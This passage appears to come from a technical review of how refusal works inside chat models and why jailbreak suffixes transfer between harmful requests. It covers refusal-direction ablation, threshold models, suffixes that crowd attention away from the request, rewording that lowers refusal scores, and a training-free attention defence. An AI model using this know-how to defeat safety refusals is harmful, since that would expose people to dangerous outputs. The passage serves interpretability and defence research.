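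Overlap is a less convincing explanation for the five-dimensional cones, because the five basis directions of each cone are at right angles to each other. At least one of the five must have a cosine of 0.45 or less with d, so removing it would leave at least 80 percent of the activation along d. Refusal in these models may therefore depend on more than one direction. But the researchers found the cones by optimising directions for their effect on refusal, and a model may not use all of those directions on an ordinary request.

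Wang and colleagues also studied refusals unrelated to safety by instructing the models to refuse everything and then asking harmless questions. Removing the directions derived from harmful requests did not reliably stop these refusals. The last section raised the possibility that different harms share only an output, such as the words of the apology. If the refusal direction merely controlled those words, removing it should also have stopped the instructed refusals. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of refusal may be worded differently, but it suggests that the direction has a role earlier in the process.

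### Why averaging always produces a shared direction

The difference in means averages over many kinds of harm, so it produces a single direction even if those harms have nothing in common. Suppose a model distinguishes ten kinds of harm, each harmful request activates one of ten perpendicular components of length 1, and the harmless requests average zero. With an equal mix of harms, the difference in means is a tenth of the sum of the ten components, and every harmful request has a cosine of about 0.32 with it. The ten harms therefore appear to share a direction that comes only from the averaging.

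The ablation test partly makes up for this. In the example, removing the averaged direction takes away only a tenth of each component, so a model with ten separate mechanisms should still refuse. If every harmful request also activates a shared component of length 1, at right angles to the others, the difference in means has a cosine of 0.95 with the shared component. Ablation then removes all of the shared component but still only a tenth of each specific one.

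| What a harmful request activates | What ablation leaves | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| A shared component only | Nothing | Refusal stops |
| One of ten separate components | 90 percent of that component | Refusal mostly continues |
| A shared component and one of ten specific ones | 90 percent of the specific component | Refusal stops if the specific component cannot cause it alone |

Real components are unlikely to be so neatly arranged, and the direction also depends on the mix of requests. If most of the harmful requests are about hacking, the direction will tilt towards whatever is specific to hacking. The choice of harmless requests matters too. Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, found that directions computed against harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones did not control refusal in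 a small Qwen model, which suggests that the usual difference in means captures topic as well as refusal. Researchers can avoid averaging over harms by computing a separate direction for each.

### What an adversarial suffix does to the direction

Arditi and colleagues used the refusal direction to examine an adversarial suffix that worked on an unusually wide range of requests on Qwen 1.8B. They gave the model 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction. The similarity was high for the requests alone and with the random string, but with the suffix it fell to about the level of harmless requests.

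The random string shows that adding text is not enough to produce the drop. The suffix lowered the cosine across many different requests, so the refusal direction is a plausible explanation for why the suffix carried over between them. But the researchers tested only one suffix, chosen because it worked so widely, on one small model, and did not sort the requests by severity. The measurement also cannot show how the suffix lowers the cosine. It might push against the refusal direction or crowd out the request so that nothing activates the direction.

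### Does the direction track grammar?

Another blog post argues that the refusal direction has more to do with grammar than with harm. Its author wrote 20 sets of two instructions and two statements. In each pair, one text was about something harmful, such as making a bomb, and the other was about something harmless, such as making a candle. The author then measured each text's position along a direction in nine models, from DistilGPT-2, with 82 million parameters, to Llama-3.1-8B.

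Partial eta squared measured each factor's importance. It is the variation due to the factor, divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that none of the factors explains, so it runs from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.638 for register (whether the text was an instruction or a statement) and 0.083 for harmful content. In 77 percent of the sets, the harmless text was further along the direction than the harmful text.

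However, this was a different direction from the one Arditi and colleagues tested. It came from 15 pairs of replies such as "I can't" and "Of course", while theirs came from requests. A direction that separates refusing replies from agreeing ones may not separate the requests a model refuses from those it answers. The author also averaged activations over all tokens instead of using the template tokens. Some of the nine models were base models, which rarely refuse. The experiment also measured only positions, not whether the direction affects refusal.

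The design also makes register likely to show the larger effect. Turning an instruction into a statement changes most of the sentence, while replacing the bomb with a candle changes very little. An average over all tokens would probably shift more with register along almost any direction, and a comparison with random directions would have shown whether this direction is unusual.

The author tried a second direction, based on the differences between harmful and harmless instructions, and register still dominated, by 0.613 to 0.006. But this direction was the first principal component of those differences, the direction along which they vary most. Wang and colleagues note that principal component analysis first subtracts the average. That step would remove what the differences have in common, which is what the difference in means measures.

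In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that grammar affects refusal, because they used the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found for Gemma 2 2B. They searched the model's first five layers using sparse autoencoders, which are trained to split activations into many features that are each rarely active. They looked for features that respond to grammatical form and also move the activations further along the refusal direction. One of these features was associated with imperative verbs, the form used for commands.

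Klerings and colleagues added this feature to harmful requests that the model had answered when they were not phrased as commands. The model then refused all of them, whereas adding randomly chosen features produced refusals in only 18 percent of cases. The feature had a weaker effect on benign requests that merely sounded harmful, turning 49 to 66 percent of the answers into refusals, depending on the grammatical form. Suppressing it made the model give harmful answers to only 8 of 100 commands that it had refused. Refusal in this model seems to depend on both harm and grammar. They also found that harm was about equally detectable in the activations whatever the grammar, so refusal does not change with grammar simply because the model fails to recognise harm.

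The link with grammar seems to come from training. In the post-training data for three families of open models, 59 to 87 percent of prompts ended in a command, depending on the model and the training stage. Klerings and colleagues then trained a Llama base model with safety examples phrased only as commands. For 85 percent of requests in the most vulnerable grammatical form, the model gave a harmful answer at least once in ten attempts. With varied safety examples, this fell to 8 percent, but the rate for commands rose from 0 to 23 percent.

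Grammar could therefore distort comparisons between mild and severe requests. According to the blog post, requests in severe categories may use standard instructional phrasing more often, while milder ones vary more in wording. If so, severe requests could lie further along the refusal direction partly because of how they are phrased.

### Is refusal spread over several layers?

The replication on Llama-3.1-8B also tested whether refusal depends on a particular layer. The best single direction came from layer 12, and removing it at all 32 layers made the model comply with 97 percent of harmful requests. Removing each layer's own direction at that layer also gave 97 percent, and leaving only layer 12 untouched gave 98 percent. The author concluded that refusal is spread redundantly over the layers and that no single layer is necessary.

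Leaving layer 12 out of the ablation is a weaker test than it seems. The residual stream carries forward whatever layer 12 adds, so ablation at layer 13 can still remove it if the two layers' directions are similar. A better test would block layer 12's contribution and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

Apparent redundancy among layers fits both a shared refusal direction and the harm-specific account. If many layers write to the same direction for every kind of harm, disabling one layer will not stop refusal, but a suffix that counteracts the direction can still work on all harms. Some layers might instead mainly handle fraud and others weapons. Disabling any one layer would then have only a small effect on the average over a mixed set of requests, which could also look like redundancy. Reporting each layer's effect separately for each harm category would distinguish the two cases.

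### What this means for the three accounts

The ablation results are hard to reconcile with a strict harm-specific account, in which each harm has its own complete route to refusal. Removing an averaged direction should leave most of each route intact, yet refusal almost disappears. A looser version could still hold, where separate detectors for fraud, weapons and other harms all write to the same direction. A suffix that counteracts this direction would then work across harms, but a suffix that evades only the fraud detector would not.

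Ablation does not settle whether the shared-mechanism account or the mixed account is right. A component specific to weapons might strengthen refusal but be unable to cause it alone. Ablating the shared direction would then still stop refusal, but a suffix that only weakened that direction might work on the scam request and fail on the weapon request.

Ablation also doesn't show whether severe requests are harder to jailbreak. It moves every request to a position of 0 on the refusal direction, wherever it started, while a suffix may shift a request only part of the way. The published averages don't rule out a difference between mild and severe requests either. In the tests by He and colleagues, 1.4 percent of 572 requests is eight requests, which could be spread across all kinds of harm or concentrated among the most severe.

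A more informative experiment would set each request's position along the refusal direction to a chosen value instead of removing the direction. In the toy example, experimenters might place the scam and weapon requests at 3.5, just above the threshold, and compare how often the model refuses each. The rates should be the same if only the direction matters. If the model refused the weapon request more often, something outside the direction must also contribute to that refusal. Repeating the test with mild and severe requests on the same topic would show whether this extra contribution depends on the severity of the harm or only on its category.

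## Why a push away from refusal can carry over to severe requests

A suffix can stop a model from refusing by lowering a request's activation along the refusal direction. Whether it also works on a worse request depends on how high that request's activation starts and how much the suffix changes it. A simple threshold model gives the outcome in each case. Ball and colleagues measured these quantities in four real models, using almost a million request-suffix pairs in each.

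### The threshold model

Let s be a request's score, meaning the position of its activation along the refusal direction. The model refuses when s exceeds a threshold t. A suffix lowers the score by a push p, so the model still refuses if

s − p > t.

Suppose t = 5, a request for help with a minor scam has a score of 6, and a request for help with a weapon has a score of 9. The scam request needs a push of 6 − 5 = 1, and the weapon request needs a push of 9 − 5 = 4. A suffix with a push of 1 lowers the scam request to 5, so the model answers it. The same suffix lowers the weapon request only to 8, so the model still refuses. The suffix fails to carry over even though a single mechanism produces both refusals.

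The suffix could still carry over in three ways. The search might find a larger push than the scam request needs. The two requests might have nearly equal scores. Or the suffix might set the score to a fixed value instead of subtracting from it.

The search could plausibly overshoot because it scores a suffix by how likely it makes an agreeable opening, which can keep rising after the model stops refusing. A search on the scam request might end with a push of 4.5, which is also enough for the weapon request. The very general suffix in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* brought harmful requests down to about the level of harmless ones, which is further than necessary.

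Training could produce nearly equal scores. If developers reward a model only for refusing correctly, as OpenAI did before GPT-5, the reward is the same whether the weapon request scores 6.4 or 9. The reward therefore gives no direct incentive to move severe requests far above the threshold. If the weapon request scored 6.4, a push of 1.5 would bring both requests below the threshold.

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how a suffix can dominate the information that reaches the last tokens before the answer. The request could then contribute so little that the score might end at 3 whatever its starting value.

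| Case | Scam request | Weapon request |
|---|---|---|
| Barely sufficient push of 1 | 6 → 5, answered | 9 → 8, refused |
| Overshoot, with a push of 4.5 | 6 → 1.5, answered | 9 → 4.5, answered |
| Nearly equal scores and a push of 1.5 | 6 → 4.5, answered | 6.4 → 4.9, answered |
| Score fixed at 3 | 6 → 3, answered | 9 → 3, answered |

The three explanations make different predictions. If suffixes overshoot, success should fall as the target's starting score rises, and transfer should work better from severe requests to mild ones than the other way round. If the scores are nearly equal, transfer should work about equally well in both directions, and even a barely sufficient suffix should work on most requests. If the suffix sets the score to a fixed value, transfer should again work about equally well in both directions, but the measured push should be larger on severe requests, as it is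 in the table (3 for the scam request and 6 for the weapon request).

Experimenters could test this by plotting each request's score with the suffix against its score without it. A constant push gives a line with a slope of 1, and a fixed score gives a flat line. Real suffixes may fall in between. For example, a suffix that halves every score would move the scam request to 3 and the weapon request to 4.5, so the model would answer both.

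If all requests started with nearly equal scores, or if a suffix always produced the same score, the suffix would work on almost every request or almost none. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that even their strongest suffixes worked on only 20 to 60 percent of requests. Either the requests' starting scores differ enough to change the outcome, or the same suffix affects some requests more than others.

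### Two directions instead of one

The model can also represent the harm-specific account. Suppose the model refuses fraud requests when their score along one direction exceeds 5, and weapon requests when their score along another direction exceeds 5. Let d₁ and d₂ be these directions, each of length 1, with a cosine of c. A suffix that pushes by p along the fraud direction shifts the activation by −p d₁. The weapon score then changes by

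−p (d₁ · d₂) = −cp.

A push of p along one direction therefore gives a push of cp along the other. If c = 0, the suffix has no effect on the weapon score. If c = 1, the two directions are the same and the single-threshold model applies.

Suppose a search on a fraud request with a score of 6 produces a push of 3, which lowers the score to 3. The table shows the effect of the same push on a weapon request with a score of 9.

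| Cosine c | Weapon score with the fraud suffix | Further push needed | Fraud push needed for direct transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 4 | None is enough |
| 0.25 | 8.25 | 3.25 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |

With c = 0.5, the fraud suffix fails on the weapon request because 7.5 is still above the threshold. But it is a useful warm start, since a search that begins from it needs a further push of only 2.5 instead of 4. Search time may not fall in proportion to the push required.

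The same two directions can also allow direct transfer if the weapon request is easier, scoring only 6 like the fraud request. A fraud suffix with a push of 1, just enough for the fraud request, gives a push of 0.5 along the weapon direction and fails, but one with a push of 2 gives a push of 1 and succeeds. So when two directions have a cosine of 0.5, a suffix can transfer between equally difficult requests if it pushes at least twice as far as the first request needs. Joad and colleagues typically found cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, which are close to this value, although not all of their directions concerned harm.

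The mixed account can also be described as two directions with a positive cosine. With c = 0.5, each direction could be the sum of a shared component and a component of its own, with all three components at right angles to one another and each given a weight of √0.5, or about 0.71. "Two overlapping mechanisms" and "a shared core with additions" describe the same geometry. To distinguish them, researchers would have to alter the shared component and see whether both kinds of refusal weaken.

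The formula assumes that the suffix pushes only along the fraud direction and that the effect stays the same in later layers. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* gives a reason to doubt the second assumption. It found that ablating one refusal direction changed how strongly activations aligned with another direction at right angles to it, so later layers can connect two directions that look independent in one layer. The paper proposed a stricter test that counts two directions as independent only if ablating either one leaves the model's alignment with the other unchanged throughout the network. A cosine measured at a single layer may therefore underestimate how much a push carries over.

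### A test with 40,000 suffixes

Ball and colleagues tested whether these quantities predict transfer in Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters), Vicuna (13 billion), Llama 2 (7 billion) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). For each model, they found 100 suffixes for each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, changing only the random starting conditions. Each of the model's 10,000 suffixes could transfer to 99 other requests, so each regression used 990,000 observations.

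They defined three measurements, all at the layer where the refusal direction worked best:

- Refusal connectivity is the request's score without a suffix. If a is the request's activation and v is the refusal direction, it is a · v.
- Suffix push is how far the suffix lowers that score. If a′ is the activation with the suffix, it is a · v − a′ · v.
- Orthogonal shift is the length of the part of the change from a to a′ that is at right angles to v.

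The toy example from the first section, with the direction (0.6, 0.8), shows how the suffix push and the orthogonal shift differ. Suppose a suffix moves the scam request from (4, 3) to (1, 2.5). Its score falls from 4.8 to 2.6, so the suffix push is 2.2. The whole change is (−3, −0.5), with a length of about 3.04. The orthogonal shift is the part at right angles to the direction, which has a length of 2.1. A suffix can therefore change an activation a lot without pushing it far from refusal.

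Some patterns were visible before any regression. The three least successful suffixes in each model barely reduced the average alignment of harmful requests with the refusal direction, while the three most successful reduced it sharply. Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. Some suffixes also failed on the request they were found on but worked on others. The threshold model explains this last pattern, because a suffix with a push of 2 that was found on a request with a score of 9 fails there but succeeds on a request with a score of 6.

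The researchers then used logistic regression, which predicts the odds of success from the measurements. They put the measurements on a common scale, so a coefficient of β means an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds by e^β. They also gave each target request and each suffix its own baseline, because trials that share a request or a suffix are not independent. The joint regressions also included products of the measurements, most of which had small effects.

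| Measurement | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity, alone | 0.31* | −1.54 | 0.08* | 0.07* |
| Suffix push, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Orthogonal shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Refusal connectivity, joint | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18* |
| Suffix push, joint | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, joint | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
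| Variation explained, joint | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

*Not statistically significant.

In the joint regressions, suffix push was the strongest predictor of success in every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity was stronger. A push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 21 (e^3.05) on Qwen, but only by about 3 on Llama 3.2. When considered alone, a larger orthogonal shift was associated with more success in all four models. In the joint regressions, its effect became negative in Vicuna and Llama 2 and shrank in the other two. This is likely because strong suffixes tend to move activations a long way in every direction, so a large orthogonal shift often accompanies a large push.

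The refusal direction here is an average over many harms, so any component specific to weapons or fraud would be mostly orthogonal to it. An orthogonal shift could therefore affect these harm-specific components. But the measurement records only the length of the shift, which can be the same whether the shift suppresses a weapon-specific component, strengthens it, or has nothing to do with refusal. So the weak and inconsistent coefficients don't rule out such components.

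### Similar requests and shared harms

Ball and colleagues also tested whether a suffix transfers better between requests with similar meanings. They measured similarity in two ways, with the chat model's own activations and with a separate model that represents the meanings of sentences. Similarity increased the odds of success in all four chat models, but it explained at most 4.8 percent of the variation when measured with activations and at most 0.6 percent when measured with the separate model. Adding similarity to the joint regression for Qwen raised the share explained only from 68.8 to 69.3 percent.

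This counts against a purely harm-specific account. If a suffix found on a fraud request defeated only the refusal of fraud, success should depend heavily on whether the target resembled the source. But a small share of variation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only 9 of the 99 targets share the source's category (JailbreakBench has ten requests in each of ten categories). Suppose a typical suffix worked on 40 percent of requests in the source's category and 10 percent of the others. Given how much requests and suffixes varied on Qwen, even a perfect measure of category would then explain only about 3 percent of the variation.

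If the rate in other categories were 1 percent, category would explain about 15 percent. The observed 4.8 percent is well below that, but similarity of meaning is an imperfect measure of harm category. Two requests for a persuasive letter may look similar even though one concerns fraud and the other hate speech. The result therefore makes strictly separate mechanisms unlikely but is still quite consistent with the mixed account. A regression on the harm categories themselves would be a more direct test.

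### Does the push matter, or where it ends?

Suffix push and refusal connectivity are not independent measurements. Push is the starting score minus the ending score, and connectivity is the starting score. Suppose the odds of success depend only on the ending score e, and that the log of the odds falls by k for each unit of e. Since e = s − p, this gives

−ke = kp − ks.

A regression on s and p will therefore give a positive coefficient for push and a negative one for connectivity (the starting score), even though only the ending score matters. Suppose a suffix with a push of 2 lowers the scam request's score from 6 to 4 and the weapon request's score from 9 to 7, and the model answers the scam request but refuses the weapon request. The push is the same for both, so the higher starting score is associated with failure only because it leads to a higher ending score.

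This could also explain why Vicuna looks different. On the common scale, the ratio of the two coefficients would equal the spread of the pushes divided by the spread of the starting scores. The results fit this if pushes varied 2.4 times as much as starting scores on Qwen, 2.6 times on Llama 2, but only 0.7 times on Vicuna. Ball and colleagues did find that starting scores varied most on Vicuna, so connectivity may have the largest coefficient there because requests start further apart, not because Vicuna refuses differently. The regressions also included all 100 requests, some of which Vicuna answered without any suffix. Those requests would strengthen the link between a low starting score and compliance.

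The result is still not trivial, because suffixes could have prevented refusal without changing the score, and push would then have predicted nothing. In three of the four models, the measurements explained about half of the variation or more. But a correlation can't show that lowering the score stops the refusal, since a suffix might do both separately. When the researchers altered requests or the search in line with these findings, success changed modestly in the expected direction.

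A better regression would use the starting and ending scores instead of the starting score and the push. If the starting score still predicted failure among requests with the same ending score, something outside the refusal direction would have to be counteracting the suffix. The mixed account predicts this for severe requests that have an additional component.

The separate regressions provide some evidence about the three explanations for carry-over. If each suffix lowered every request's score by a fixed amount, a higher starting score should mean less success, even in a regression with no other predictors. This pattern was clear only on Vicuna. On the other three models, the effect was small and not significant, as expected if starting scores are nearly equal or if suffixes bring different requests to similar ending scores. Starting scores were more concentrated on those models, although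 they still varied. The evidence is weak because each model has only 100 requests, and therefore only 100 starting scores, no matter how many suffixes the researchers tried.

### Does each suffix push every request equally?

The simplest threshold model gives each request a difficulty and each suffix a strength. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using jailbreak templates, which are ready-made texts wrapped around a request. They tried 1,212 combinations of 91 templates and 300 harmful requests on 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. For every model, they estimated each template's strength and each request's difficulty, then subtracted both effects from the model's compliance rates.

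What remained after subtracting strength and difficulty was closely correlated between models that shared a pretraining run, and much less correlated between models trained separately on the same data. The gap between the two correlations was 0.210 before the subtraction and 0.525 after it. Noise alone would not produce this pattern, so some templates worked unusually well or badly on particular requests, in a way that depended on the pretraining run.

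This doesn't refute a constant push, because a threshold can produce the same kind of leftover. Suppose the scam request scores 6, the weapon request scores 9, and two templates have pushes of 2 and 5. Both templates get 100 percent compliance on the scam request, but on the weapon request the weaker template gets 0 percent and the stronger one gets 100 percent. The best additive fit to these four rates misses each by 25 percentage points, even though the scores follow the threshold model exactly. Researchers would need to measure the scores directly to test whether the push is constant.

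The study is also a reason to be cautious about applying Ball and colleagues' numbers to other models. Among pairs of models pretrained in separate runs on the same data, only 27 percent had the same most successful template. Ball and colleagues tested one trained version of each model, and some requests might score quite differently on a second version.

### Severity and the refusal score

Neither study graded its requests by severity, so Ball and colleagues' results can't show whether worse requests start higher along the refusal direction, or whether suffixes found on mild requests fail on severe ones. *HarmLevelBench* (2024) does use graded requests, and their harm level affected compliance in a way that depended on the complexity of the jailbreak. Measuring starting scores and suffix pushes on a collection like that would test the threshold model's assumption that worse requests have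 higher scores.

The evidence is also weaker for Llama 3.2, because transfer was so rare. The joint regression estimates that an average request and suffix have about a 3 percent chance of success on Qwen but only 0.14 percent on Llama 3.2. Push was still a significant predictor on Llama 3.2, but the measurements explained far less of the variation. All four models are also small and old by current standards.

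Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, provides evidence from a larger and newer model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters. He measured refusal scores for 647 harmful requests without suffixes, each in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version with the same intent. Scores were in units of the standard deviation among ordinary harmless requests. Depending on the version, the average was 2.5 to 3.1 for requests the model answered and 6.3 to 8.3 for those it refused.

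These averages fit a threshold, though not a perfectly sharp one. Karne also set a cut-off of 3.44, which only 1 percent of ordinary harmless requests exceeded. Among the indirect versions, 94 percent of those the model refused were above the cut-off, but so were 27 percent of those it answered. Part of the overlap may arise because he counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once in eight attempts.

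The same experiment shows that the score doesn't measure severity. The model answered 12 of the requests in their blunt version and 340 in their indirect version. For 284 requests, it refused the blunt version and answered the indirect one, and their scores fell by an average of 5.0 between the two even though the severity hardly changed. Two automated graders judged the answers against the original requests, and both found at least one harmful answer for 86 percent of the requests that the model had refused in the blunt version but answered in a softer one.

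Rewording a request can therefore move it by more than the average gap between requests that Gemma refuses and those it answers. A severe request in polite, indirect language may start closer to being answered than a petty one in blunt language, and a suffix found on the petty request would then push the severe one further than it needs.

### Universal perturbations in image classifiers

Researchers faced a similar puzzle in image recognition years before they studied suffixes. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that adding one faint pattern to photographs could make a classifier mislabel most of them. For each of six networks, a single pattern changed the labels of 78 to 94 percent of images not used to find it. For one network, a pattern fitted to only 500 images worked on more than 30 percent of new ones. The images belonged to 1,000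 classes, so the pattern carried over to classes it had not been fitted to.

The proposed explanation concerns the decision boundary, the surface that separates images with different labels. Each image has a shortest route across the nearest boundary. A single small pattern can take many images across if these routes lie mostly within a few shared directions, but not if they point in unrelated directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues proved a version of this for flat boundaries in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017). The size of the pattern needed grows with √m, where m is the number of shared directions, whereas the size of the random noise needed grows with √d, where d is the number of values in the image. For a small colour image with 3,072 values and 10 shared directions, √m is about 3 and √d is about 55.

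Flat boundaries did not fully explain the results, so the researchers also considered curved ones. A boundary that bends towards an image is easier to cross, and they found directions in which the boundary bent this way for most images. They estimated these directions from 100 images on a small network, and random patterns built from them fooled the network on nearly 85 percent of new images. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) also found that different images largely share such directions, and the survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes universal patterns as concentrated in them.

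The explanation resembles the model with two directions and a positive cosine, and it shows that universality doesn't require a single direction. The same network had many universal patterns, and the researchers found cosines of at most 0.1 between the ones they compared. Refusal may be an easier case than image recognition, because a suffix only has to move requests across one boundary. But a pattern adds the same numbers to every image, while a suffix is text whose effect on the activations can depend on the request before it. An image's distance from the boundary corresponds to a request's difficulty, but nothing in the image experiments corresponds to the request's severity.

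## How a suffix crowds out the request

A suffix could also prevent refusal at an earlier stage, by limiting how much information about the request reaches the tokens where the model determines how to begin its answer. If almost none gets there, the model is hardly more likely to refuse a request about a weapon than one about a scam. This is one way the threshold model's fixed score could arise.

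### Where information about harm collects

Attention only carries information forwards, so a suffix cannot change the activations at the earlier tokens of the request, including whatever the model has computed there about a bomb or a forged permit. But that information still has to reach the last template token to affect how the answer begins.

*Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied this route in six open chat models. Each layer has several attention heads, which independently gather information from earlier tokens. The researchers gave the models harmful requests, but replaced what the heads took from the template tokens with what the heads take from those tokens when the request is harmless. Doing this at a few important heads moved the models strongly towards compliance. Replacing what the heads took from the request itself had much less effect in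 most models. The template tokens apparently collect information about harm, and the last of these tokens relies on that information more than on the request.

Attacks interfere with how the template tokens collect information about harm. In Llama-3-8B, Leong and colleagues tested at each layer whether the activations at these tokens looked more like those for harmful or for harmless requests. The share that looked harmful started low and rose sharply in the middle layers when an attack failed, but rose only modestly when an attack succeeded. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the template tokens can still collect this information later on. Reinserting them partway through an answer gave a much clearer sign of harm than the answer's own tokens did.

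### How a suffix displaces the request

An attention head gives each available token a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so any weight on a suffix leaves less for the other tokens. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its weight to the request and 0.4 to the template. If an added suffix gets nine times as much weight as those two combined, the request's weight falls to 0.06.

Weights alone can mislead, because a token with a large weight may have little to pass on. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore measured what each group of tokens contributes to the result. Let y be the vector that attention adds at the last template token in one layer, and let c be the part of y that comes from a particular group of tokens, summed over all heads. The group's dominance score is

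D = (c · y) / (y · y).

The scores of all tokens add up to 1. For example, suppose y = (8, 6), with (7, 4) coming from the suffix, (0, 1) from the request and (1, 1) from the template. Since y · y = 100, the suffix has a score of 0.80, the request 0.06 and the template 0.14.

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared suffixes on 30 harmful requests to Gemma 2 2B, averaging the scores over the upper half of the layers. Suffixes found by search scored about 1.5 times as high as other added text of similar length, including random words, instructions about style and a handwritten jailbreak. In successful attacks, the request contributed very little. In one example, the contribution of a request about a bomb began to fall after layer 7, and the suffix dominated after layer 15.

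A small change to the threshold model shows what this could mean for severity. Let s be a request's score without a suffix, b the score if the suffix supplied everything, and w the share that still comes from the request. The score with the suffix is then

w s + (1 − w) b.

The table uses the previous section's scores of 6 for the scam request and 9 for the weapon request, with a threshold of 5 and b = 2.

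| Request's share w | Scam request | Weapon request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, refused | 9, refused |
| 0.6 | 4.4, answered | 6.2, refused |
| 0.3 | 3.2, answered | 4.1, answered |
| 0 | 2, answered | 2, answered |

As w falls, the gap between the two requests shrinks from 3 to 0. A suffix that only partly displaces the request can work on the scam and fail on the weapon, while a stronger one works on both. Real models are not this simple, since dominance scores are not shares of a refusal score, but the example shows why suffixes that crowd out more of the request should also be more universal.

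### Tests of the route

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether suffixes work through the template tokens by taking 1,000 successful attacks and stopping one later group of tokens at a time from attending to the suffix. Nearly every attack failed when the template tokens couldn't attend to the suffix, but attacks failed only occasionally when the answer's opening words couldn't.

The researchers also tested whether the attacks in the first result failed only because the model no longer wrote "Sure". They began the answer with an agreeable opening themselves and blocked the route again. For most suffixes, more than 60 percent of the attacks still failed. On this model, at least, suffixes therefore do more than promote an agreeable opening. This bears on the suspicion, raised earlier about warm starts, that suffixes carry over mainly by promoting one.

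The researchers also ran the test in reverse. They formed 300 pairs, each with a failed and a successful attack on the same request. In each pair, they copied what attention had added at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Copying at the first few tokens of the answer as well helped slightly, and copying at later tokens added little.

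### Dominance and universality

If suffixes carry over because they crowd out the request, the more universal ones should dominate more. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the dominance of 350 of their 1,200 suffixes on Gemma, averaged over 30 harmful requests, and compared it with each suffix's success rate on the full set of 741. The rank correlation was highest in the later middle layers and reached 0.55 at layer 20. On a small Qwen model, with 100 suffixes, the highest correlation was 0.62.

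Among attacks that the model refused, suffixes that work on many other requests still tended to dominate more, which is evidence that dominance is not simply a result of success. Measuring dominance on a single harmful request is also enough to show this pattern, which suggests that dominance is largely a property of the suffix.

Dominance explains only part of why some suffixes are more universal than others, since a rank correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30 percent of the variation in ranks. The most universal suffixes all had very high dominance, so high dominance looks more like a requirement for universality than a guarantee of it. The 1,200 suffixes came from only 300 searches and include some taken from intermediate steps. Suffixes from the same search probably resemble each other, which leaves fewer than 1,200 independent cases, so the published range of 0.47 to 0.62 for the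 correlation on Gemma is likely too narrow.

### A defence that weakens the strongest contributions

Ben-Tov and colleagues also turned the finding into a defence that requires no training. It takes the attention contributions from the user's text to the template tokens and reduces the 1 percent with the largest weights to a tenth of their size. It can be applied without knowing which part of the text is a suffix, or whether there is one.

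| Model | Attack success | Preferred over a reference model's answers | Correct on a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

The starting rate is 60 percent on every model because the researchers built the test from 60 percent successful attacks, 20 percent failed ones and 20 percent borderline ones, so it does not show that suffixes work equally well on the three models. The drop is still causal evidence, since the researchers changed only these contributions and most attacks stopped working. They did not test attackers who knew about the defence and searched for suffixes that spread their influence over many weaker contributions.

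Neither the defence nor the blocking experiment can show that suffixes work by crowding out the request, because a suffix affects the template tokens only through attention. Blocking or weakening that attention would also stop a suffix that pushed activations away from refusal without changing the request's contribution. The specific evidence for crowding out is the measured loss of the request's contribution, which is correlational.

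A more decisive experiment would leave the suffix in place and restore only the request's contribution to the level it has without the suffix. If the model refused again, the loss of that contribution would explain the attack. If it still complied, the suffix's own contribution would have to be causing the compliance. Experimenters could repeat this with mild and severe requests to see whether severe ones need less of their contribution restored before the model refuses.

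### Why the opening matters so much

The few tokens before and after the start of the answer have this much influence partly because of how developers train models. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the probabilities that chat models and their base models gave each token of harmful answers. The probabilities differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less afterwards. Even the Llama-2 base model became fairly safe when the researchers began its answer with a refusal phrase such as "I cannot" or "I apologize", which cut its rate of harmful answers to 330 harmful requests from 68.6 percent to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent.

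The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening times the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose a base model gives the opening a probability of 0.5 and the rest 0.9, so the harmful answer has a probability of 0.45. Training can cut this to 0.0009 by lowering only the opening's probability, to 0.001. A suffix that raises the opening's probability back to 0.5 then undoes the training's entire effect.

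Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training does little to shape what comes after an answer's opening. People who write example answers do not start with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, once the model's answers to harmful requests nearly always open with a refusal, the grader rarely scores one that opens any other way.

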